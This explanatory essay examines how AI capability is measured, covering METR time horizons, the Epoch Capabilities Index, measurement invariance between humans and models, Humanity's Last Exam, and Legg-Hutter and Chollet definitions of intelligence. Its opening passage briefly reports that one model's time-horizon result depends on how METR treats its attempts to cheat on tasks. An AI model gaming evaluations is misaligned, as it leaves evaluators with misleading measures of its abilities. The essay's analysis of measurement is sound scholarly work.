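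Both values are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that modelling choices matter more when models complete most of the tasks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's chart, one of the evaluators agreed that Opus 4.6's real horizon was too long for the tasks to measure accurately, but said that differences between models were generally significant. For some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depends heavily on how METR (2026) treats attempts to cheat.

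METR later added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in a November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

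Better data might change the comparison between the two Claude models. On the stricter 80% horizon, Lewis puts the gain from the upgrade at only about 40% of all earlier gains combined. But the oddity would soon return, because anything that doubles every seven months gains more in its latest eight months than in all the time before. METR doesn't claim that hours are units of ability. It fits an exponential because that describes past horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it warns that the results come from software tasks that are tidier than most real work.

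Lewis suggests that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A maths PhD student might quickly answer an exam question that would take someone else weeks with the textbooks. Studies of response times find a similar pattern, with people differing by multiples rather than by fixed numbers of seconds. If difficulty rises in equal steps while human time doubles at each step, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. The numbers are also consistent with treating time as the true measure of ability, in which case steady gains on a maths test are exponential gains in ability.

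### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The shape of the scale matters most when people ask whether progress is accelerating. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models began to rise faster in April 2024, going from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, about 1.95 times the earlier rate. METR's time horizons also seemed to grow faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months overall, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Many people credit the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

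Ho and colleagues are cautious about the finding. They had decided to count only a doubling of speed as an acceleration, and their estimate of 1.95 times falls just short. When they tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. The estimated acceleration also starts several months before reasoning models took off.

Lewis suggests that the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. He estimates that these benchmarks discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the same difference in ability produces a bigger difference in score. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from testing reasoning models on the kinds of tasks that suit them.

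METR also combines different sets of tasks. The shortest are single actions in software work, from a set called SWAA, and most of the others are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. Suppose a long task takes ten actions in a row and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each action right 90% of the time will complete the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that gets each right 95% of the time will complete it 60% of the time. A five-point gain on single actions therefore produces a 25-point gain on the long task. Steady improvement would look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and progress was measured on the long ones. Lewis finds that the line bends at about that point.

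Lewis's argument is incomplete for the ECI. The equation gives each benchmark its own slope, so sharper benchmarks alone shouldn't bend the line. There would have to be another problem too, such as the new benchmarks testing a different mix of skills from the old ones. Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive and would also fit a real acceleration that the index had measured correctly.

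He has a better case against the horizons, because METR fits one curve to each model's results on short and long tasks together. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A better record should not lower a model's horizon, so a single curve seems to handle the mixture badly. The join between the two sets of tasks can therefore distort the results, though this doesn't prove that the acceleration was an illusion.

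When Epoch compared the index with other measures, the bend also appeared in a group of maths benchmarks and in time horizons, according to Lewis, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Lewis would expect this because a single benchmark has no join between old and new tests, though one benchmark is limited evidence. Ho and colleagues got a similar overall rate of progress after dropping benchmarks at random, but that doesn't help much either, because a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of old and new.

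Epoch AI maintains that changes in the index's slope indicate faster or slower progress. METR is more cautious. In its note on limits, one of the original paper's main authors still believes the core results but says that many people draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when 14 models were re-estimated on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. That is reassuring about the horizon estimates, but the margins are wide enough to allow quite different slopes.

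In November 2026, the blogger Zvi discussed a METR report on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based partly on progress on the ECI, the report estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if a point on the index represents the same gain in capability in both periods.

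### Order, odds and money

Defenders of benchmarks can accept much of this and still rank the models, because stretching the scale can't change their order. Most rankings are fairly stable, though some pairs of models swap places from one subject to another. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better.

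People can often compare the sizes of large gaps, too. Lewis uses the example of democracy, which has no unit, yet the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly wider than the gap between Iceland and the United States. So we may know somewhat more about AI models than their ranks. Ranks alone would be a very poor measure of the speed of progress. A company that released 100 slightly better models in six months would climb 100 places, while a company that released only the last of those models would climb one.

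Competitions can do better than ranks. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and player A beats player B with probability

strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A player with strength 2 beats a player with strength 1 two times out of three, or at odds of 2 to 1. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, and a player with strength zero always loses, so these strengths form a ratio scale. Chess Elo ratings are logarithms of such strengths, with 400 points for each tenfold increase. A lead of 100 points gives an expected result of about 64% at any level of play, counting a draw as half a win.

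One can treat a benchmark as an opponent in the same way. A model that scores 50% wins at odds of 1 to 1 and a model that scores 33% at about 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong. The simplest form of item response theory uses essentially the same mathematics, but it requires all items to have the same discrimination, or slope, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains. The ECI can't meet that condition because its benchmarks have different slopes. One extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope (α) of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2.

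Even a perfect scale of this kind would measure only the odds of answering the questions correctly. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first pupil's odds of a right answer are 2.25 times the second's, but nobody would call the first pupil 2.25 times as good at maths. Odds are a better measure of ability in chess, since being good at chess mostly means winning. Yet Lewis notes that the best engines would never lose to a person however many games they played, and people may still hesitate to call them infinitely better.

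Time also has natural units and a true zero, so a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one. But the length of a task depends on who does it. METR's hired experts come to each task with little background, and Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks taken from maintaining its code. If all the hired experts had taken twice as long, every horizon would have doubled, but the doubling time would have stayed the same. The growth rate is therefore more robust than any single horizon, but it still measures only growth in the length of tasks.

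On balance, Lewis slightly prefers money as a measure. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, though not how much ability it adds. Economic figures also matter to people directly. A doubling of unemployment needs no interpretation, whereas few people would know whether to worry about an ECI of 300.

Money is also a distorted measure of ability. In football, the winners take most of the prizes even if they are only slightly better than the losers. Spending on AI can also rise long before anyone can find an effect on employment. One reader of Lewis's post remarked that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years, which seems a good reason to be careful about extrapolating this trend too.

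### Michell's challenge and the thermometer

Psychologists argued about this long before AI researchers did. Lewis traces the argument to Joel Michell, who objects that psychometrics, the study of mental tests, builds the assumption that traits are quantities into its models. Anyone can check that lengths add up by laying two one-metre rods end to end and comparing them with a two-metre rod. Nobody has an equivalent operation for intelligence. Makers of traditional IQ tests turn total scores into ranks, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The gap between 85 and 100 then equals the gap between 130 and 145 because the test makers defined the scale that way.

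Michell also noticed that item response theory yields distances between models only if the test items are imperfect, which is odd for an interval scale. Suppose a test has ten items that discriminate perfectly, so that every model above an item's threshold passes it and every model below fails. A model that passes seven items is more able than one that passes six, but the results don't show how far apart the thresholds are. The distances can be estimated only when models are inconsistent, sometimes failing an easy item and passing a harder one. Lewis isn't sure that this objection is fatal, because a gradually rising chance of success carries more information than a sharp threshold does. But this helps only if the inconsistency reflects ability rather than noise.

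Temperature is again an encouraging precedent, though consistent readings weren't enough to ensure that each degree represented the same change in temperature. Mercury and alcohol both expand as they warm up, but not quite in proportion to each other, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two points will differ slightly between them. To find out which liquid expands more evenly, a physicist would seem to need a thermometer that was already correct. Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature*, which Lewis recommends, describes how scientists gradually solved this circular problem by improving their theories and instruments together. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin created a scale with a true zero and true ratios by basing it on an ideal heat engine instead of any particular liquid. If such an engine takes in twice as much heat from its hot side as it gives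 out to its cold side, the hot side has twice the temperature of the cold side.

Even on Kelvin's scale, equal differences don't always matter equally. As another of Lewis's readers pointed out, one degree is far more difficult for people who work with quantum computers near absolute zero than at room temperature. If researchers ever find a principled scale of AI ability, it might also be a poor guide to which gains would change the world.

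AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists. Models don't get tired, and researchers can reset them and repeat a test as often as they like. A model's error in predicting the next piece of text also follows fairly regular laws as training increases, and Lewis thinks such regularities could conceivably lead to a theory. But halving that error doesn't make a model twice as able, just as halving someone's reaction time doesn't make them twice as clever.

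The makers of early thermometers had an easier problem than AI researchers do. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave nearly the same readings, while some measures of AI ability show linear progress and others show exponential progress. Thermometer makers could also check a new instrument in melting ice. AI researchers have no comparable fixed point, a level of ability that anyone can reproduce and that doesn't depend on current models and benchmarks.

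## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in machines?

Millions of people have sat school exams, IQ tests and professional exams, so researchers can compare a model's score on one of these tests with human scores. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. A person who passes is probably ready to start work as a lawyer. Whether the same is true of a model depends on why passing the exam indicates readiness in people.

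Candidates in a bar exam write answers to legal questions. They aren't tested on whether they can calm a nervous client, or remember on Friday what the client said on Monday. Examiners can leave these abilities out because, in people, legal knowledge comes with other skills. Anyone who passes has usually spent years reading cases and arguing about them, and could hold a conversation long before that. Lawyers disagree about how well the exam identifies good lawyers, but any success it has depends on this link between legal knowledge and other skills.

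A model may pass a test made for people without the other skills that people who pass usually have. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) mentions three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. Bar exams don't test whether candidates invent cases, because few people who know the law well would make one up and cite it in court. The lawyers should have checked, and their mistake doesn't show that every model that passes the exam would be a bad lawyer. But an exam written for machines would surely test for invented cases.

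In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* that AI systems can be excellent at one problem and fail at another much like it. Tests designed for people also rest on unstated assumptions, for example that the person taking the test has not memorised thousands of books.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, go further and say that for AI the bar exam measures only performance on the exam itself. That is hard to reconcile with Ilić and Gignac's finding that exam skills correlate with one another in machines. There is much less evidence that they correlate with the skills that exams leave out.

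### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a name for the condition that a transferred test has to meet. A test has measurement invariance if it relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the test score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the amount of the ability, g is the group, and F gives the probabilities of the possible scores. The condition means that once you know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score. A maths test full of difficult English breaks this condition because recent immigrants will score lower than native speakers with the same mathematical ability.

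A simple model of a score shows what can go wrong:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is the score of a test-taker with zero ability, λ is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and ε is noise. Suppose each unit adds 10 points for people and models alike, but α is 20 for people and 60 for models, because models remember so many textbooks. Ignoring noise, a score of 70 then means 5 units of ability in a person and 1 unit in a model. A gap of 10 points between two models would still mean one unit, as it does between two people. So we could use the test to compare models with each other, but not to compare a model with a person. If λ differed as well, the same gap would represent a different amount of ability in models than in people.

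Researchers check whether test items behave alike in people and models. The same questions should be hard for both groups, and the same answers should correlate in both. But this check would not detect the advantage if a good memory helped models equally on every item, because the results would look exactly as though the models had more ability.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran this kind of check on personality questionnaires. These contain opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", and people who agree with one generally disagree with the other. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with both. On a five-point scale, the tendency to agree regardless of content came to 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two, while the average among a million people was close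 to zero. (GPT-4's result was not statistically significant, though it exceeded 89% of the human ones.)

The total score can hide the fact that a model agreed with two opposite statements. The scorer reverses the marks for one of them, so a model that gives both a 5 ends up with a 5 and a 1, and its average of 3 looks like an ordinary personality. The models' answers also didn't sort into the five traits that appear in people's answers to the same questionnaire. These models are now old and personality is not intelligence, but a later review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), also concludes that such tests don't measure the same property in people and models.

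For tests of ability, the closest evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They gave 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, four sets of exam questions whose difficulty for students was already known. Treating the models as a class of students, they used item response theory to work out how hard each question was for the models, then compared this difficulty ranking with the one for students. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly.

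| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for models and for people | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models got right |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The medical exam is the most striking case. For 75.6% of its questions, over 90% of the models answered correctly. That works out to about 78% of the easier two-thirds and 70% of the hardest third, so questions that are hard for medical students were only slightly harder for the models. Getting the hardest questions right sets a student apart from other students, but it does little to distinguish a model, since nearly every model can do it.

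Part of the low correlation is a ceiling effect. Three-quarters of the medical questions were ones that almost every model got right, which left almost no differences to rank. Also, on every exam, most models failed at most 1.3% of the third of questions that people found easiest, so their failures were less strange than talk of jagged intelligence might suggest.

Other researchers have found closer agreement. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that questions ranked by difficulty can fall in much the same order for models as for people, though the match varies widely between subjects and tests. Anyone who wants to use a human exam to test machines therefore has to check that particular exam.

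Invariance can also fail between two models. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of school and professional subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, according to Sühr and colleagues. If the score is a simple average over questions, a model that gains 10 percentage points in law can fall from 100% to 42% in chemistry without lowering its overall score. Training a model on legal texts may raise its score a lot, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that this would raise its general intelligence.

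Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably in some conditions. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. But Sühr and colleagues argue that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People have not trained on the same data as any model, so a person who beats a model on one test may well lose to it on a similar one.

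### The museum of everything

Some benchmarks written for machines also borrow an assumption from people. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combined several language tasks into one score. Its makers reasoned that a person who knows a language can use it for any task, so a system that understood language should also manage a variety of tasks. A person who did well on all of GLUE's tasks would certainly understand English, but this inference still needed to be proven for machines.

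In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a Muppet, walks through a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room of things found on walls, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The paper's two main examples are GLUE and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's best-known creator called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects".

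Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can stand for general ability, because someone collected it in a particular place for a particular purpose. That argument alone would also rule out opinion polls. Their better argument is that if GLUE or ImageNet tested general understanding, a theory of understanding would have guided the choice of tasks, but their makers mostly used what was easy to get. Earlier benchmarks avoided this problem because they had narrower aims. A speech-recognition benchmark, for example, only had to resemble the speech that a product would need to transcribe.

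These critics object to the names given to benchmarks and the claims based on them, though they don't deny that the benchmarks are useful. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a post on Mitchell's blog, applies this objection to comparisons with people, because a system that scores higher than people on a benchmark named after an ability is not necessarily better than them at that ability.

### Five small kiwis

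We can test whether a model has the ability its score suggests by changing the questions slightly. We expect a pupil who can add up the price of three apples to do the same for three pears. Researchers at Apple tested models this way with altered maths problems from GSM8K. In one, quoted in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

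The Apple team, led by Iman Mirzadeh, tested more than 20 models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They first turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Every model's accuracy fell by less than ten points on average. They then added remarks that seem relevant but don't affect the answer, like the one about small kiwis. The drops in accuracy ranged from 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview to about 65 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

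Few adults who can do grade-school maths would subtract the small kiwis. But the Apple team didn't give the altered problems to people, and schoolchildren make mistakes of this kind. Around 1980, French researchers told primary pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so children learn to use every number they see, and a model trained on thousands of school problems could pick up the same habit. The mistake shows that a high score on ordinary problems can depend on those problems having no useless numbers, though a child or model that makes it may still be able to add.

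These models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't use the size of their losses to predict how a 2026 model would do. The score of o1-preview, the strongest of them, fell the least, which would fit a weakness that shrinks as models improve. Asking a current model about Oliver's kiwis wouldn't settle much, because the problem has been discussed so widely online that the answer is probably in its training data. A fair retest would need new problems with new distractions, given to both the models and a group of people.

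### What Humanity's Last Exam left in

Once models scored above 90% on popular tests, researchers looked for harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Riemer and Peter mention questions about the tendons attached to a small bone in hummingbirds and about closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. The organisers gave each proposed question to leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered correctly.

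The exam's early scores were low largely because the organisers had already removed questions that models could answer. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. The filter makes these scores a poor measure of how far AI was from human experts.

The filter also affects the rise in scores. Suppose a model can answer half of all the questions that experts submit. The organisers remove that half, so the model scores zero on the exam. A second model that can also answer half, but a half unrelated to the first, would score 50% on the same exam without being more able. Real models can answer many of the same questions, so the effect is smaller, but a new model still has some advantage over the models used to filter the questions.

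Scores have since risen substantially. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3% in January 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 61.4% in September. The September score covers only text-only questions, while o1's 8% was for the full set, so the two aren't exactly comparable. But this mismatch explains little of the difference, and the filter is unlikely to explain all the rest. Recent models can answer many specialist questions that the models of early 2025 couldn't.

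Riemer and Peter conclude that models have only become better at the kinds of questions the exam contains. They may be right, but they offer no evidence to distinguish this from a wider improvement. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so better maths could explain much of the rise in scores. The exam's makers say that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do independent research or had general intelligence.

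The exam is also an odd way to compare machines with people, because hardly anyone could answer more than a small part of it. A professor of Hebrew who knew nothing about hummingbirds would score very badly, and nobody would think the professor less intelligent for it.

### When a low score misleads

Critics of benchmarks usually worry that scores overstate what models can do, but scores can also understate it. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker with a mouthful of food performs badly but is still fluent. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that neither failing nor passing a task establishes whether a machine has the ability being tested.

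Some image-recognition networks confidently label a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus. This doesn't prove that they see nothing as people do, because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels that may not include "stripes." When Firestone and a colleague asked people to choose from labels like the machine's, they often picked the machine's answer. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same limits before comparing them. A tester can make people choose from the machine's labels, or blur an image so that the machine can't use details too fine for human eyes.

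Language models have similar troubles, such as difficulty with the JSON format. In *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault make the related complaint that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, rewards humanlike perception and so gives models scores that are too low.

Anyone who dismisses a model's pass in the bar exam because machines are unlike people should be equally careful about interpreting its failures. A model that gets a maths problem wrong because of an irrelevant remark about small kiwis might be unable to reason, or it might only have learned that the details in school problems usually matter. A researcher could test which by warning the model that some details may be irrelevant and seeing whether the mistakes stop.

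### Should a good test carry over?

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that machines don't need their own tests of intelligence. In their view, any test that measures intelligence accurately, directly, completely and exclusively in people must also work on models, provided the models can take it in a suitable form. If a test gives absurd results for models, they conclude that it wasn't that good a test for people either.

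Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault use IQ as their example. OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on an online test from Mensa Norway, which in a person would be better than about 99% of the population. They find this ridiculous, and blame the way IQ tests reward knowledge and speed. In their view, neither is what most people mean by intelligence, and models have far more of both than people do. The tests work tolerably for people because those who know a lot also tend to reason well.

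The argument is sound, but it depends on the word "exclusively". If nothing except intelligence affects the score, measurement invariance follows automatically. But it is hard to tell whether a test meets that condition when only people have taken it. A spring scale seems to measure mass on Earth, and someone who had never left Earth might have no reason to doubt it. On the moon, the same scale would show about 10 kilograms for a 60-kilogram person, because it responds to gravity as well as mass. One can say that it never measured mass directly, and that a balance with weights on the other side would have worked in both places. But someone on Earth would need a theory of gravity or a reading from the moon to discover this.

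When o3 scores 136 on an IQ test made for people, psychologists learn that the test depends on something that varies less among people than between people and models. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault take this as a reason to build a better test, and propose a game called Starburst in which players work out the physics of a fictional universe by watching its sky. They say that models' results match their own intuitions about how intelligent the models are. This is weak support, because a critic who doubts that models are intelligent won't share those intuitions. They also have very few results from people, who take between 5 and 50 hours to play.

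They want benchmark makers to publish the full distribution of people's scores and explain how they recruited the participants, which would be useful whoever is right about intelligence. Many benchmarks report one number for "human performance", and a model that beats it by 20% might be slightly above average or better than almost everyone.

### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) answers yes. Its four authors, two of them philosophers, rely less on any particular benchmark than on a demand for equal treatment. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where they work, they think general intelligence requires breadth across subjects and depth within them, but not perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has mastered every field.

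Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The lowest is passing for a person in conversation. In one study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any people achieve. Chen and colleagues say that leading models reach the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

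Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and published a longer version on Marcus's blog. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in new and varied environments, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on tests. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

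In one study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models gave confident verdicts anyway. A score based only on the verdicts would not show this difference. Developers might be able to train it away, though, and some people are overconfident too.

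Measurement invariance explains why the same evidence can count for more in a person than in a machine, despite the appeal of treating them equally. When a stranger talks sensibly for ten minutes, we infer a lot because we know what else usually comes with sensible talk in people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this argument in the comments at Daily Nous, using the example of fruit in a grocery store. He can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if he knew that many people were working hard to make things that merely looked like fruit. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci describes his letter to *Nature*, in which he also denies that the human mind and language models are directly comparable.

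This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from machines, and Chen and colleagues can answer that we already have more. We call people intelligent without requiring them to win an olympiad medal and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. Critics of Chen and colleagues still want a different kind of evidence, about whether machines can handle unfamiliar situations and hold back when they should. In people, exam results are informative about these abilities mainly because the two are linked, and nobody has established that link in machines.

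Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. The example shows that correct output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. It doesn't show that language models lack intelligence, because none of them works that way, and such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a system that worked very differently from people could ever do well enough for him to call it intelligent. He said no, not on the basis of output alone. On this view, even a perfect score on every benchmark would leave open whether the model was intelligent until researchers knew how it had produced its answers.

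## Can a test be built from a definition of intelligence?

Raji and colleagues complained that no theory of understanding guided the choice of tasks in GLUE and ImageNet. Some researchers have instead tried to define intelligence first and then work out what a test of it would have to contain. That would answer part of the map-territory objection, because everyone would at least know what the scores were supposed to represent.

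### A formula that nobody can calculate

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews many earlier definitions, then defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

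Their formula adds up an agent's success over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, as long as the total reward on offer is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
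- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. If one game takes a 10-bit program and another takes a 13-bit program, success in the first counts eight times as much. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial can fit all four numbers and give 58 as the next.

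Under this weighting, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, counts as very unintelligent. Chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the formula, because nobody can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Researchers can lower their estimate of K by finding a shorter program, but they usually can't know whether an even shorter one exists.

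Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to estimate the measure by sampling. They generated random programs, used them as environments and averaged the rewards that simple learning agents earned. These averages ranked the agents in a sensible order, but the environments were nothing like real settings such as an office or a hospital.

The weights are also not fully objective, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, so it would get a large weight and Deep Blue would score well. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice makes little difference to K for reasonable languages. But a difference of only ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitably contrived language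 can make almost any agent look intelligent or stupid. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects simplicity as a justification for the weights.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thought that AI researchers had confused intelligence with skill. A developer can give a system skill at almost any task by writing in the right rules or supplying enough practice, so skill alone says little about the system's ability to learn. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified a good deal, his formula gives each task this much credit:

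skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew beforehand, and experience is what it got from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from anything covered in that practice. If two people who knew nothing about card games learn one to the same standard, the first after 10 hands and the second after 10,000, the first gets far more credit. Legg and Hutter's formula also rewards agents for learning quickly, but it doesn't penalise an agent for having all the right strategies built in.

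Chollet's definition specifies what should count against a high score, but some familiar problems remain. He too defined his terms using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The definition leaves out, for example, the intelligence of a judge who learns slowly but decides hard cases well.

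Instead of calculating the formula, Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), to hold priors and experience constant. Its puzzles use only "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, which psychologists think people have from early childhood. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples.

An easy puzzle of that kind uses a black grid of five rows and five columns. In the first example, the input has a red square at the left end of the second row, and in the output that whole row is red. In the second, a blue square at the top of the fourth column becomes a full blue column. In the third, the input has a red square at the left end of the bottom row and a blue one at the top of the middle column. Both become full lines in the output, and the square where they cross is blue. The solver then gets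 a new grid with a green square at the left end of the third row and a yellow one at the top of the second column.

The answer is a green row and a yellow column, with yellow where they cross. "Blue covers red" also fits the third example, but it gives no answer for green and yellow, so the solver has to find the more general rule that columns cover rows. The puzzle requires no language or schooling, but it does require a knack for coloured grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

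### Three versions in seven years

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Two people who took the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to the organisers' report on their 2024 competition. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored only about 20%, using a program that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. The best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% at great expense.

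The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, regards this history as evidence that the test works. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 while making little progress on the puzzles. Scores rose only with models that reason at length before answering. If that is right, ARC-AGI-1 separated reasoning from knowledge, which Desai and colleagues found most reasoning benchmarks don't do.

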